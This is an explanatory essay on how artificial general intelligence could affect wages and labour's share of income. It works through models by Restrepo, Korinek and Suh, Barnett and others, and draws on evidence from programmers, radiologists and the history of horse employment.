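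### From one task to the whole economy

Workers can escape a low wage ceiling by moving to a task that machines do badly. Restrepo, who teaches at Yale, asks what happens once machines can do every task. He assumes the economy develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of compute. For physical work, computers control the machines that do it. He also assumes the supply of compute grows without limit.

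Restrepo discloses in a first-page footnote that he has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. Anthropic sells the kind of technology he models. Anyone can check his proofs, so the connection is mainly a reason to look closely at the assumptions behind his more reassuring results.

He starts with the amount of work done on each task:

work done = hours of human labour + (compute used ÷ compute needed to replace one hour)

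If ten chip-hours replace one human hour on a task, then 40 hours of human work and 600 chip-hours add up to 40 + 60, or 100, human hours of work. People and machines are interchangeable at a fixed rate within each task. The tasks combine into the economy's output with constant returns to scale, which means that doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles output.

Restrepo then sorts work by whether growth depends on it. Work is a bottleneck if its quantity or value must rise without limit for output to grow indefinitely. His examples include producing energy, housing and feeding people, deliveries, science and national security. Other work is supplementary, because the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed and its price stays reasonable. He suggests this may include arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support, judging and even academic economics.

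An invented economy shows what happens to the bottlenecks. Ten people make a single product, and each unit needs one design and one inspection. A person can do one design or one inspection a day. A computer needs 1 unit of compute for a design but 1,000 units for an inspection, because inspecting is hard for machines. Without computers, five people design and five inspect, so they make five products a day, or half a product per person.

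If this economy had a million units of compute a day but left all inspection to people, it would make only ten products, and almost all the compute would sit idle. If it used most of the compute for inspections, even at 1,000 units each, it could make about 1,009. Restrepo therefore concludes that machines eventually take on all bottleneck work, including the work they do least efficiently. He gives the same answer to economists who expect people to keep some essential tasks because of comparative advantage. The ten people can go on inspecting alongside the machines, but they now do about 1% of the inspections.

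Each inspector saves the economy 1,000 units of compute a day. Since 1,001 units make one complete product, the inspector's daily work is worth just under one product, and in a competitive market that is what the inspector earns. In Restrepo's general result, too, a person's wage settles at the compute needed to replace them in the task that is hardest for machines, multiplied by what a unit of compute can produce.

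If the supply of compute doubles, the economy makes about 2,008 products. The inspectors still earn just under one each, so their share of income falls from 1% to 0.5%. As compute keeps growing, the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls toward zero even though nobody's pay has fallen. Output also depends less and less on whether people work. Even before the doubling, if five of the ten inspectors stopped working, output would drop only from 1,009 products to 1,004. Restrepo's title comes from this result.

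How soon this could happen depends on how much compute it takes to replace people. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and, on one estimate, its long-run limit at 10^54. Eight billion brains at 10^16 operations a second each would total nearly 10^26. If machines needed as much compute as brains do, the labour share could not drop below half until the world's computing capacity had grown about 80,000-fold, or roughly sixteen doublings. If machines needed much less compute, it would take fewer doublings.

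Some supplementary work might stay entirely human. Its pay would still be below the cost of the machine, because otherwise employers would automate it. In Restrepo's account, this work stays human because so many people are available to do it that their pay is too low to justify using compute. People would have familiar work to do, but their wages would not rise.

Thompson and colleagues doubt that any amount of compute could replace everyone. They give the example of athletes, since people watch sport to see human beings struggle. They add that such exceptions hardly affect the result, because output can grow without limit as long as machines can do enough of the work that growth depends on.

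### Why pay could end up higher

In the chip example the wage ceiling drops from $27.40 to $4.61, yet in Restrepo's model wages stay positive and end up, on average, above their level before AGI. One reason is that only compute gets cheaper in the chip example, while in Restrepo's economy compute can make almost everything, so other goods get cheaper too. If every price fell by 30% a year, a wage of $4.61 after five years would buy as much as $27.40 does now. In that case, a worker whose wage equals a fixed amount of compute has a fixed standard of living. Workers lose out if compute gets cheaper while rent and food do not.

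People can also change tasks. In the invented economy, the most a person can earn by designing falls to a thousandth of a product a day, so everyone moves to inspecting, and pay rises from half a product a day to almost one.

Restrepo's proof that average pay can't fall uses a thought experiment. Suppose one worker in a hundred moves to a zone without AI and works as people did before. With constant returns to scale, their output there equals their old wages. The rest of the economy loses their current output, which equals their present wages. If the gain were bigger than the loss, moving them would raise total output, and a competitive economy would already have done it. So present wages must, on average, be at least as high as the old ones.

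The average wage can stay the same while some workers lose almost all their pay. Suppose that five of the ten people can only design and the other five can only inspect, and that before computers they made five products a day and shared them equally. Afterwards each inspector earns just under one product a day and each designer about a thousandth of one. The ten wages still add up to five products, so Restrepo's guarantee holds, but the designers have lost 99.8% of their pay.

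The comparison also starts from an economy with no computers. Thompson and colleagues object that today's economy is already partly automated, and that it isn't clear whether workers would gain from moving to full automation. They cite evidence that wages fall when machines take over the tasks in which workers are most expert.

Wages would do better if compute could also do scientific research. In Restrepo's extension of the model, improving technology makes both people and compute more productive, so wages grow. But output grows faster than wages, and the labour share still tends to zero.

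Whether wages change gradually or suddenly depends on what limits automation. If the limit is the supply of compute, pay in each line of work changes gradually, with temporary dips as workers leave a newly automated task. If the limit is AI's abilities, employers automate a task as soon as a system can do it, and pay can drop suddenly. People whose work machines can't yet do may earn a large premium until their last remaining task is automated. Cost does not currently seem to limit AI agents on programming tasks, so a sudden drop looks more likely there.

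### Rising wages before a collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, start from a similar place but give a less comforting account. They rank tasks by complexity, measured by the compute a machine needs, and assume that machines can do every task below a line that keeps rising. Machines do the tasks below the line, and people concentrate on those above it. Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of work that only people can do, but it also crowds people into fewer tasks. In the model, wages first rise and then fall.

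Workers lose their advantage once the share of tasks that machines can do exceeds this threshold:

machines ÷ (machines + workers)

Here, one machine means a unit that can do one worker's work. If there are as many machines as workers, the threshold is half of all tasks. With ten machines per worker, it is ten-elevenths, or about 91%. In a simulation of the second case, wages climbed steeply until machines could do about 80% of tasks, and then dropped by about 85%. If the real economy behaves like this, rising wages are weak evidence that workers are safe, because wages would peak shortly before they collapsed.

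Investment in more machines raises the threshold, so wages depend on whether capital grows faster than automation. They also depend on how complex human work can get. If there is no limit, and enough complex tasks remain, wages can rise forever. If the brain's finite capacity sets a limit, machines eventually reach it, and wages then collapse however much people save and invest.

Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the future. When machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by roughly 2% a year and wages nearly keep pace. When machines take over all tasks within twenty years, wages rise a little at first, then collapse before the twenty years are up. When machines take over all tasks within five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth version, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that machines can't do. Wages collapse in this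 version too, but begin to recover around the ninth year, once enough new capital has made workers scarce again.

In Korinek and Suh's model, with values chosen to match today's economy, full automation lowers the wage from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, a fall of nearly two-thirds. But 0.5 is also what a worker would earn in the model if nobody had ever automated anything. So full automation could leave workers no worse off than in a world without machines, as Restrepo proves, and still cost someone working today most of their pay.

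A government could prevent the collapse in wages by slowing automation. In one simulation, a planner who wants wages to grow as fast as possible lets automation run freely for fourteen years and then holds it back. Wages keep growing, but the economy eventually gives up almost all the output it could have produced. Society might also choose to reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, which would have a similar but smaller effect.

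### If machines can't do physical work

These results change if AI is much better at thinking than at moving things. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) builds on the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that many things people do without effort, such as seeing, walking and handling objects, are hard for computers. He splits Restrepo's tasks into cognitive and physical ones and makes the physical ones far more expensive to automate.

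If some essential physical task needs people no matter how much compute is available, labour's share of income does not fall to zero. Suppose output depends equally on cognitive and physical work, and each kind always earns the same share of income. If machines take over the cognitive work and people keep the physical work, workers as a group receive half of all income indefinitely. Their pay then rises with output, so plumbers and nurses would grow rich alongside the owners of compute.

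If automating physical work takes a very large but finite amount of compute, people keep that work only for a time. In Bara's numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of cognitive work. Machines take over the cognitive work after about 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92. The dates are not meaningful, because the example treats an estimate of the world's computing capacity per second as its total for a year and assumes a workforce of only about half a million people. But those figures don't affect the order of events or the conclusion that a finite compute requirement only delays the fall in labour's share, as long as compute keeps growing.

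Compute might stop growing. Thompson and colleagues point out that chip features are approaching the size of atoms. They also note that Restrepo assumes compute will grow without asking who would pay for it. If some tasks remain too expensive to automate, investors may have no reason to build the computing capacity needed to automate them. In Bara's version of the model, a limit on compute can protect workers in the same way as a task that machines cannot do.

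*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, also bases near-term projections on the split between cognitive and physical work. It divides workers into two groups. One does management, professional, sales and office work, which AI can increasingly do. The other does everything else, such as building or electrical work, which AI does not directly affect. The paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios.

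In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. Pay is 11.5% lower for cognitive work than without AI, and 34% higher for other work. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, partly because a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. The labour share falls from 60% to 45%. Since 45% of an economy that is 32% bigger is about 59% of the original one, workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI, and the owners of capital receive all the gain.

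The same model also gives much milder results. In the modest scenario, GDP is 1.6% higher by 2030 and unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults how fast they expected AI to advance. The median answers imply about 8% higher GDP and about 4% lower cognitive employment by 2030. The projections stop at 2030 largely because the model does not allow for rapid progress in robotics.

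### When land and energy run short

Restrepo's guarantee about average wages fails if production needs something that neither people nor compute can supply. Workers in the zone without AI would have to outbid data centres for land and electricity. Restrepo accepts this, but replies that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. Wages could fall even as that total rises, which would leave workers who own no land worse off.

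Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, follows this line to its end. His article for Epoch AI uses a standard formula in which output depends on technology, labour, capital and land:

output = technology × labour^*a* × capital^*b* × land^*c*, where *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

A wage equals what one more worker adds to output. If AI systems can do everything workers do, running more of them is like adding workers. Companies can also add capital, but nobody can add much land, so each extra worker eventually adds less.

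The effect can be slow. Suppose that *c* is 0.1, and that labour (people and AI together) and capital both grow a thousandfold. Output grows about 500-fold, so the wage halves. Doubling the productivity of technology would be enough to offset this. With the same *c*, wages would fall to a tenth only after labour and capital grew ten-billion-fold. But the formula assumes that an economy can always make up for missing land by adding more of everything else. If each unit of output needs some minimum of land or energy, wages would fall much faster.

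Barnett expects that for some years better technology will raise wages more than additional AI workers lower them, because AI systems would speed up research as well as production. In the long run he expects the opposite, since progress has physical limits. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding AI workers would keep pushing wages down.

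Before modern growth, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because when pay dropped too low, people died and labour became scarce again. For machines, the lower limit is the cost of running them. Barnett argues that this will eventually be less than the cost of keeping a person alive, since AI systems don't tire and should in time do more with each unit of energy. He also thinks data centres could compete with farms for land and so make food more expensive.

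Today's hardware is some way from that point. Ten H100s draw up to 7 kilowatts, which costs 70 cents an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Even if the chips were free, the wage ceiling in the earlier example would be $5.60 for an eight-hour day, which is enough to feed a person in most countries. For the ceiling to fall below subsistence, machines would also have to use much less energy per task than in that example.

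Barnett puts the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three within twenty years and two in three within a hundred. These are guesses and do not come from the formula. The argument also depends on competition pushing up the price of scarce resources. Using a simple model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, Song (2026) finds that automation raises the rent on scarce assets only if people spend less on automated goods overall, which frees money to bid for those assets. Generative AI did much of the algebra, and according to the draft, the proofs still need a final manual check.

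Very low wages would not necessarily mean poverty. Barnett is broadly optimistic about living standards because people could live on investments, government payments or charity. He later wrote *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) with two co-founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. The paper argues that wages might collapse while most people became much better off. That argument relies partly on income from investments, which many people do not have.

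### Workers and horses

The Nobel prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief had made the general argument decades earlier by comparing workers with horses. According to Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026), the United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920. By 1960, its farms had only about 3 million horses and mules. Counts differ, but nobody disputes the rise and fall. The number of horses kept rising for decades while railways replaced stagecoaches and the telegraph replaced mounted messengers, because people still needed horses for farm work and for hauling goods around cities. Then tractors and lorries took over that work.

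The comparison with horses is a reply to people who take comfort from history. In 1910, anyone could have pointed to seventy years of growth as evidence that machines made more work for horses. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015) imagine such a person dismissing worries about the horse's future as a fallacy.

Rising output per worker is also a poor guide to whether employers will go on needing the workers, because it can hide a decline in demand for them. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, noted that dividing each year's harvest by the falling number of horses made the horses look steadily more productive, even as tractors were making them uneconomic. He saw the same pattern in telephone operators, whose output per head would be highest when only one was left.

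Leontief thought that a general pay cut would only delay the machines. In the chip example, a worker paid $25 an hour loses the task after about three months, but could keep it for another seventeen months by accepting $15. A newspaper article, *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016), makes the same point about horses, for whom smaller rations of oats might have delayed the tractor but would not have stopped it.

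Leontief noted that people, unlike horses, can reason and vote, and he wanted them to use that power to shorten the working week and support workers' incomes. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can also revolt, or own the machines that replace them. They suggest that robots could fund something like the yearly dividend Alaska pays its residents from an oil fund. Restrepo likewise suggests treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns.

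Ownership and votes protect people less than they seem to. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's estimate that the poorer half of the population generally owns little more than 5% of all wealth. The Alaskan dividend was $1,884 in 2014, which is a useful supplement but not enough to live on. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI companies could turn their wealth into overwhelming political power, which would weaken people's votes just as people came to depend on them.

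People also decide what to buy, which horses never did. Economic Forces argues that human labour could be displaced as horses were only if no dollar spent paid for human work at any point in the supply chain. Suppose that AI takes over 85% of the economy, and that people still do 30% of the work in the rest, which includes care for the elderly, surgery and live performance. Workers would then receive at least 4.5% of all income. That is well above zero but far below today's share of about 60%, so the economy would have to grow about thirteenfold before workers as a group earned as much as they do now.

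So far, Leontief's fears for workers have not come true. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* notes that American unemployment passed 10% in 1982, when a long upward trend seemed to support him, but that it has generally stayed well below that level since and median real wages have not fallen. Horses' employment record looked just as good in 1910, so whether the comparison holds now depends on whether there is work that people will keep paying other people to do.

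## Why might human work keep its value?

People might go on earning a good living after machines outpace them for at least five reasons. They can specialise in whatever they do least badly compared with machines, which is their comparative advantage. They can do the part of a job that delays the rest. Cheaper output can attract more customers. Someone has to check what machines produce and answer for the mistakes. And new tasks keep appearing, some of which customers want a person to do. Any of these could disprove the fifth line of the John Henry argument, that no other well-paid task is left for displaced workers. If AI could do every task better than people, however, only comparative advantage and customers' preference for people would still clearly apply, and neither guarantees a decent wage.

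### Comparative advantage

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may one day do everything better than people but thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs. A worker has an absolute advantage at a task if he does it with fewer resources than others, and a comparative advantage if he gives up less other output to do it. In Smith's example, a venture capitalist types faster than his secretary but hires the secretary anyway because typing would take time away from his deals.

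An AI system doesn't get tired, but the world has only so much compute, so using it for one purpose means giving up another. Smith imagines an amount of compute that can create either $1,000 of value by replacing a doctor for an hour's appointment or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor creates $200 of value in that hour. Society gets $1,000 if the AI sees patients and the doctor is idle, but $2,200 if the AI does engineering and the doctor sees patients, even though the AI is five times as good a doctor.

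Suppose that an hour of compute can produce 20 memos or 10 lesson plans, and that a person can produce 1 memo or 0.8 of a lesson plan in an hour. The machine is far better at both, but it gives up two memos for each lesson plan it writes, while the person gives up only 1.25. The person should therefore write lesson plans. An hour of that work frees 0.08 of an hour of compute, enough for 1.6 memos, while the person could have written only one. This example shows who should do which work, but not what the work pays.

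In an hour, the person writes 0.8 of a lesson plan, which replaces 8% of an hour of compute, so nobody would pay the person more than 8% of the price of an hour of compute. The person earns at most $4 an hour if compute costs $50 an hour, and at most $40 if it costs $500. The wage can't fall below 5% of the price of compute, because employers would then hire people to write the memos too. The principle guarantees that some trade is worth making, whatever the price of compute, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. American employers covered by the federal minimum wage could not legally offer the job at $4 an hour.

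*Why I'm worried about job loss* objects that comparative advantage implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. A critic in *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one.

Readers also told Smith that compute would become too cheap for any of this to matter. He replied that cheap AI makes society richer, which increases demand for what AI does best, so the value of compute in its best use rises without limit. Restrepo's model supports only part of this reply. In an economy where doubling every input doubles output, an extra unit of compute is worth less as compute becomes abundant, until its value levels off above zero. It rises again only if technology improves. So people's work keeps some value, but abundant compute alone doesn't raise that value.

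Machines may also work alongside people at the task people are comparatively good at, as in the earlier example of the inspectors. Restrepo compares this with trade between countries, in which a large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price. Suppose there are 1,000 hours of compute and 100 hours of human work, and customers want equal numbers of memos and lesson plans. People spend all their time on lesson plans and write 80. Machines spend 664 hours on lesson plans and 336 on memos, which brings the total to 6,720 of each. People supply about 1% of the lesson plans, at a price determined by the machines' costs.

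Hiring someone also has costs that don't shrink with the wage. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of Smith's defenders reasonably points out that lower-quality human work would also be much cheaper. The same discussion also raises the overhead of dealing with people, which is a harder objection to answer. If each hour of the $4 work takes up three minutes of a manager who earns $100 an hour, supervision costs $5 and the job isn't worth offering.

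When handing work between people and AI is expensive, an employer may save money by giving AI a step that a person does more cheaply. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps, some of which AI does one after another in a chain. Suppose a job has three steps. The first and third cost $1 each with AI. The second costs $8 with AI and $5 with a person, and checking the AI's work costs $4 each time it hands over. If the person does the middle step, there are two checks and the job costs $15. If the AI does all three, there is one check and the job costs $14. In the paper's data, AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones.

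Smith never claimed that good jobs were certain. When he reposted the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026, he stressed that the argument needs a limit on AI that doesn't also limit people. Compute is such a limit, but energy and land are not, since people need them too. He thinks motor vehicles replaced horses because the two competed for city land and for the time of the people who looked after them. He therefore favours laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land people need.

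He also worries about sudden reversals. If AI took over medicine and compute later became too valuable to use on patients, society would need doctors again after medical schools had declined for a decade.

Comparative advantage holds even if AI can do every task. But the resulting wage could be $4 or $40, and there would be no wage if dealing with a person costs more than the compute that person saves.

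### Bottlenecks

Other economists expect good wages because AI will do most of a job and not all of it. A bottleneck task limits total output however fast the other tasks become. Suppose that a report takes ten hours and AI makes nine of them instant. A person can now finish ten reports in the time that one used to take, but no more than ten, because each report still needs an hour of human work. If AI did its nine hours' worth ten times as fast instead of instantly, the gain would be only about fivefold:

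speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 10) ≈ 5.3

If AI does nine hours of the work on a ten-hour report, the remaining hour of human work gains value because it now completes a whole report instead of a tenth of one. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a future in which AI does 90% of a job and everyone works on the other 10%. Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, asks when that last tenth becomes a better job and when it becomes a smaller one that fewer people do.

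Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, describe a case in which automating part of a job makes the job better. They build on a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In their model, the qualities of all the tasks in a job are multiplied together, so one badly done task spoils the product. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker spends more time on the others and does them better.

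Suppose a job has four tasks and an eight-hour day, and the quality of each task equals the hours a person spends on it. Working alone, the person gives each task two hours, and output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine does three of the tasks at quality 2, the person can spend all day on the fourth and bring it to quality 8. Output rises to 2 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 64, even though the machine does its tasks no better than the person did. The table shows what happens as the machine improves, leaving out the machine's cost.

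| Quality of the machine | Output if a person does the fourth task | Output if the machine does everything | What the person adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 48 |
| 4 | 512 | 256 | 256 |
| 6 | 1,728 | 1,296 | 432 |
| 7 | 2,744 | 2,401 | 343 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0 |

The person becomes more valuable to the employer until the machine reaches quality 6, and is worth nothing once the machine matches a full day of human attention. A reader commenting on the economist Alex Imas's article *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* told white-collar workers, "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not." Korinek and Suh found the same pattern for the whole economy, with wages that rise before they collapse.

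Imas thinks employers will try hardest to automate jobs that consist of few tasks, because they save a worker's salary only when the worker is no longer needed for any task. If automating one task costs $10 million and the worker is still needed for nineteen others, the employer pays both the $10 million and the salary. Imas therefore worries more about the roughly 3 million Americans who drive trucks than about management consultants, even though consultants have higher AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. Gans and Goldfarb also argue that exposure scores overstate displacement when a job's tasks depend on one another.

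Who benefits also depends on which tasks are left, according to work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that Gans summarises. If software takes over accounting clerks' routine bookkeeping, the remaining problem-solving requires more expertise, so pay can rise while fewer people qualify for the job. If software takes over the tasks that need the most expertise, more people can do what remains, so employment can rise while pay falls.

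The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the idea to whole economies in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They treat tasks as weak links, so unlimited output of some can't make up for a shortage of others. They estimate that if American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. The estimate is rough because they used ChatGPT to judge which tasks businesses had automated each year, a step they call heroic.

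The economists' model predicts annual growth of only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues past patterns. If AI makes the whole economy advance as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only after machines take over the last weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. A critic who writes as Bayesian Investor thinks machines will take over the last links much sooner, and in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the economists' fastest scenario.

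### What happened when programmers got faster

The best direct evidence of bottlenecks comes from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, before and after the adoption date.

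The tools came in three generations: software that completes a line as the programmer types, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. Among programmers who had adopted all three, the number of lines of code rose more than 17-fold, commits (saved bundles of related changes) rose 180%, projects started or worked on rose 50%, and releases (finished versions that other people can install) rose 30%. The gains were smaller for measures closer to a product that someone could use.

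The drop-off fits a process in which people must still review code, combine it and decide when to publish. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. The higher this number, the more easily one can replace the other. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, just as extra wheels are useless without an engine. At 0.25, if code and human effort count equally, unlimited code with the same human effort would raise output by only 26%.

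People may adopt a tool just as they begin a burst of work, which would exaggerate its estimated effect. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis with coding tools that don't use AI, and the main estimates held up. Counting releases may understate the gain, because a team can put more into each release. The study also lacks direct measures of quality and data on most companies' internal software.

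Customers were another bottleneck. Since mid-2025, more new apps have appeared on the main app marketplaces, though the increase varied widely between them. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four marketplaces studied. Either the extra apps were poor or people need time to find them, but the data don't show which.

So far the study supports the economists who expect bottlenecks, but it doesn't show that programmers' pay has risen as a result, and it covers tools only up to early 2026. Agents can also try to review code and publish releases, and the bottleneck would move or disappear if they learned to do these tasks reliably.

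### Radiologists after Hinton's forecast

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, are the standard example of a profession that was predicted to disappear but didn't. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technique behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training them. According to Inside Story, he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

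Hinton's ten years have now passed. Gans reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. The average radiologist earned $571,000 that year, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Hospitals are also short of the technologists who operate the scanners. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Mike Jones (2026) puts the shortage in the San Francisco Bay Area at 600.

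Hinton was closer to the truth about reading scans than about jobs. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, published in The Lancet in January 2026, radiologists using AI found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. In interim results, radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings. That is a large reduction, but screening mammograms are unusually uniform scans, and reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job.

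Gans explains that AI does well at detection tasks with plenty of clean, labelled images. Most questions a doctor might ask about a scan don't meet those conditions. Someone also has to decide what to look for and choose the right program, because no system can yet take any image and work out the diagnosis without a prompt. In O-ring terms, a machine has taken over some tasks, and the radiologist has more time for the others.

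Ten good years for radiologists are weak evidence about the next ten. Their high salaries partly reflect a limited supply, since training places are restricted. Law and insurance also keep a doctor in charge of most diagnoses, which protects the job even where the software is better. In the O-ring example, the worker's value is highest shortly before it vanishes, so we would expect record pay both in a secure profession and in one about to lose its last tasks. Hinton wrongly inferred from progress on one task that the whole job would disappear, and he had no way of knowing when the other tasks would be automated.

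Bottlenecks protect wages only while AI can't do the bottleneck, and in Restrepo's model that protection eventually ends.

### Growing demand

If AI makes workers faster, customers may buy enough extra output to keep them all employed. Imas imagines a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten a day and customers still want only about ten in total, nine workers lose their jobs. But if a lower price leads customers to buy more than a hundred a day, the firm has to hire more workers.

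Bessen has made the condition precise. It depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose that a machine cuts the labour in each unit to a fraction *a* of what it was, and that the price falls in the same proportion. With an elasticity of *e*, employment changes to this multiple of its old level:

*a*^(1 − *e*)

When the labour needed per unit falls, employment grows only if the elasticity of demand is above 1. If that labour halves, employment doubles at an elasticity of 2, stays the same at 1, and falls by 29% at 0.5.

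This assumes that labour is the whole cost. If wages make up half the price of a product and the labour needed to make it halves, the price can fall by only a quarter. Sales must still double to keep everyone employed, which takes a price elasticity of demand of about 2.4. If the firm keeps part of the saving as profit, the required elasticity is even higher.

Demand also responds less to lower prices as people get what they want. Bessen found this pattern in textiles, steel and cars, where employment rose for decades as prices fell and then declined once most customers had enough. A family that owned one set of clothes in 1820 would buy several more if cloth got cheaper, but a family with full wardrobes would not. This gives some reason for hope about mental work, because few households can afford a lawyer, a private tutor or custom software, and demand for these may be where demand for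 cloth was in 1820.

Optimists often cite the Jevons effect, named after the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that Britain burned more coal after engineers built steam engines that needed less of it. Cheaper steam power made engines worth using for many more purposes, and every one of those engines needed coal. But the extra mental work doesn't have to go to people. If AI makes legal advice a hundred times cheaper and people ask for a thousand times as much, the demand for compute will soar, but lawyers will benefit only if each piece of advice still needs some of their time.

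The app figures give a small reason for doubt, since more new apps did not mean more use. But they cover only consumer apps in their first months, and much of the demand for cheap software probably comes from businesses that want a program for one purpose. The history of bank tellers shows that growing demand can sustain employment for a while, then fail to do so after technology changes how people use the service.

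Growing demand is no help if AI can do the whole task, just as it was no help to the human computers after 1945.

### Checking and responsibility

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as machines do more of the work, the scarce resource will be people who can check it and take responsibility for it. The cost of automating a task falls as compute gets cheaper and AI learns more. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because it depends on a person's time and on how long it takes to find out whether something worked. They sort work by the two costs:

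| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues expect pay to move away from work that anyone can measure and towards people who set the aims, verify the results and accept liability for them. They note that people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, whose quality they can judge in seconds. In the paper's terms, a short program that either runs or crashes belongs in the "safe zone" because its result is easy to check. An investment plan that an agent drafts in a minute, but that will take ten years to prove right or wrong, belongs in the "runaway risk zone". The paper is theoretical and offers no wage data.

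Checking work takes much less time than doing it, so checking can keep everyone employed only if output grows a great deal. In the earlier example, reviewing a delegated four-hour task took half an hour. If the agent always succeeded, reviewing would fill the same staff's hours only if the firm produced eight times as much.

Catalini and colleagues also raise the best objections to this idea. People learn to check work by doing it, and if AI takes over the work that beginners do, few will become experts able to catch its errors. They call this the missing junior loop. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Kay Wu (2026) describes the same difficulty in her field, where nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. Experts also train their own replacements, since every correction they record can become training data.

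Checking is hard, too, when the machine is usually right. A radiologist who reviews a hundred AI readings a day, 99 of them correct, is looking for one mistake and may stop looking carefully. Paul Yi, a radiologist at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, said in Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* that the role "requires a whole mental rewiring."

Employers can avoid hiring more people to check AI output. They can use a second AI system to check the first, though Catalini and colleagues warn that systems with the same blind spots will miss the same errors. Or they can skip the check, which may be profitable for a firm if other people suffer the losses from its mistakes. Strict liability rules would remove much of the incentive to skip checks and so raise the demand for human checkers.

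Taking responsibility for an AI system's results may also require money more than labour. A company that guarantees the results has to be able to pay when they are wrong, and an insurer can do that with far fewer people than the system replaces. A worker with modest savings can't credibly promise to cover a $10 million error. But he can lose his licence or his reputation, so courts and patients may still want a named person to sign.

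If AI could do every task better than people, then on skill alone it would take over checking work too. People could still be needed to sign off on that work for as long as the law or the public insists on a human signature.

### New tasks

Machines have always taken over tasks while new tasks appeared. Acemoglu and Restrepo described both forces in a 2019 paper, which Gans summarises. Machines take over work that people used to do, which is the displacement effect, while innovation creates new tasks at which people have the comparative advantage, which is the reinstatement effect. Smith's examples of new work are digital media marketing and dance therapy, neither of which was a job in 1950.

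David Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. That is strong evidence that economies create new work, and some of it is as well paid as the work it replaced. But Acemoglu and Restrepo found that, while new tasks roughly made up for the ones machines took over in the four decades after 1947, they fell well short in the three decades after 1987.

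New tasks may matter less than the job titles suggest. Jones and Tonetti point out that if every task is a weak link, adding more tasks can reduce output, because a longer chain has more places to break. They prefer to think of most innovations as new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with oxen and now with satellite-guided tractors. On that view, a new job title often describes an old task done with new tools, and machines can take over the new version as they did the old one.

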